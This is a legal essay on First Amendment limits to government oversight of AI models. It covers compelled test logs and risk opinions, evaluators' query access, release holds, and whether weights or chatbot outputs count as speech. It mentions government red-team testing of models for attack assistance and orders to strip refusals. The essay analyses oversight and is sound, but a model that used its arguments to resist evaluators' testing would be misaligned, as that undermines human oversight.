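Keeping test logs confidential makes it harder for the government to defend its demand for them as a regulation of commercial speech. Bernal and the *Sanchez* majority called disclosures commercial speech because they informed buyers or investors, and logs that the government keeps confidential inform neither. The agency would do better to argue that it is gathering evidence. The developer's best answer would be *NetChoice*, but that case concerned reports that companies had to create. If the developer could show that the agency was punishing it for criticism, it would have a separate retaliation claim. No court has decided a First Amendment challenge to a demand for AI test logs.

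The agency now asks the developer for a written opinion on whether the model poses an unacceptable risk of mass deaths, and why. To answer, the developer would have to predict what criminals will do and decide how much danger is acceptable. Under *NetChoice* and *Sanchez*, a court in California would probably apply strict scrutiny, even if the agency promised to keep the answer secret.

The government could still win, because preventing a pandemic is about as compelling an interest as any, and the Supreme Court has deferred to the government on such dangers before. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. Mark and Scher note that the government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was planning an imminent attack. The government would have more trouble showing that the agency needed the developer's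 opinion, since the agency could collect the logs or test the model itself, and let its own scientists write the assessment. This objection becomes stronger as CAISI does more testing.

The agency could avoid much of the problem by drafting its questions carefully. It could ask how many of the 200 answers would help an attacker, which safeguards were switched on, and whether the result crossed a limit in the developer's own safety policy. The developer can answer these questions from its records, and its responses would give the agency most of the information it wanted.

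If a law requires a developer to publish its risk report, the government can again argue that the law informs customers. A hospital choosing between two models might want to know how often each helps an attacker, so a duty to publish that a model helped with 31 of 200 test questions has a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. But the developer could argue that a confidential filing would serve public safety just as well, or that the number is misleading without context, since a search engine might help with 25 of the same questions. A provision requiring the developer to call its own product a catastrophic risk would be highly vulnerable under *NAM v. SEC* and the California cases.

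SB 53 reduces this danger by letting each developer write and publish its own framework instead of answering the state's questions. A company explaining its own approach has a weaker argument that the government is imposing a viewpoint. The developer must still describe how it assesses catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and no court has ruled on whether that requirement violates the First Amendment.

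**Query access for evaluators.** An agency seeking query access wants the developer to open an account, not to write anything. The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools objected to a law that made them give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and reasoned that nobody would take the recruiters' views for the schools' own. Likewise, nobody would think a developer endorsed an answer about viruses that a government scientist extracted from its model.

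A developer would argue that a model's answers are the developer's own speech, because it trained the model to give some answers and refuse others. This argument is strongest if officials order the developer to remove the refusals. The developer could cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Apple argued in its dispute with the FBI that an order to write code was compelled speech, but the case ended before any court ruled on that claim. The government could largely avoid the issue by asking for a version of the model the developer already has, and its case would be stronger still if that version went only to evaluators.

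### Release holds and the encryption cases

If a model is speech, an order to hold its release is a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would meet this standard. The 1979 injunction against the hydrogen bomb article is a rare exception, but it concerned a weapon already known to work.

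The most useful cases about software concern encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and didn't let applicants go to court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the case left no binding precedent.

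Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. But it also said that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

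The second part of that ruling has mattered more since. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which judges upheld software restrictions for similar reasons, including export limits on nuclear-reactor simulations and restrictions on files for making untraceable guns.

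### Whether weights are functional or expressive

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, partly because they read *Bernstein* as leaving object code unprotected. They compare weights to object code because nobody reads billions of learned numbers or discusses them one by one. The *Bernstein* panel said only that its ruling was narrow and that much software "surely is not" expressive. Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose lift shafts and foundations get no First Amendment protection even though architects use drawings to discuss them.

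The main counterargument is that a language model's function is to express things. A skyscraper would still be useful if nobody admired it, whereas a model that produced no text would be useless. A developer could also point to a film on a DVD. Nobody can read the data on the disc, but the First Amendment protects the film. The government would answer that a filmmaker chose every scene, while a developer doesn't know what text its model will produce for most users. The developer might reply that it spent months training the model to be honest, or polite, or unwilling to discuss weapons, and that these are editorial choices.

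No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech, and the answer may depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A researcher who posts weights with a paper, so that others can study and modify them, has a claim quite like Bernstein's. A company that keeps the weights secret and sells access can hardly say that it is using them to communicate, so its claim would have to rest on the model's outputs.

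### Whether a model's answers are speech

People keep their First Amendment rights when they use AI to express themselves. In October 2024, a federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of a California law against deceptive election material, in a case brought by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice. When a chatbot answers a question, it is harder to say whose speech the answer is, because no person chose the words.

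In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but the judge found that it hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

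The Supreme Court has only once come close to deciding whether the First Amendment protects choices made by AI. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a social network's choice of posts can be protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if the owners left the choice to an AI tool. She suggested that a human's decision might then be too remote from the result for it to be protected.

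The developer's best argument is probably the rights of listeners, because they don't depend on who or what is speaking. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign senders had no rights of their own in the matter. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion LegalTech made a similar argument based on a statute in its short-lived lawsuit over Fable 5, claiming that Congress's protection for "informational materials" covers the model and its answers.

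The government could counter that some answers work more like tools than ideas. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had urged customers to follow it without thinking, and the court held that instructions used in this way were not protected speech. This reasoning fits an AI agent that breaks into a network on command well, because the agent sends instructions to machines, but it doesn't fit a chatbot that explains how viruses spread, because a person decides what to do with the explanation.

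### What a lawful hold would need

Even if a model is speech, the government can sometimes require a licence before its release. The Supreme Court set the conditions in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films, and in later cases. Mark and Scher summarise them as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to the courts, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. A licensing system that doesn't depend on the content of speech, such as permits for events in a park, doesn't need all of these safeguards.

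The government can reasonably argue that a hold based on tests of hacking ability is content-neutral, because officials want to know what the model can do to a computer. A hold based on advice about pathogens is harder to defend because the danger lies in the information itself. A judge might apply strict scrutiny, and the government would then have to show that a filter on those answers wouldn't be enough. A hold based on a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail.

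The existing routes to a compulsory hold would do badly on the *Freedman* conditions. If the White House made its testing framework binding, the 30-day limit would help show that decisions were prompt, but developers couldn't check their own models against classified standards. An export order like the June letter to Anthropic can come with no deadline and little judicial review. The *Bernstein* panel faulted the encryption rules partly for the lack of access to the courts.
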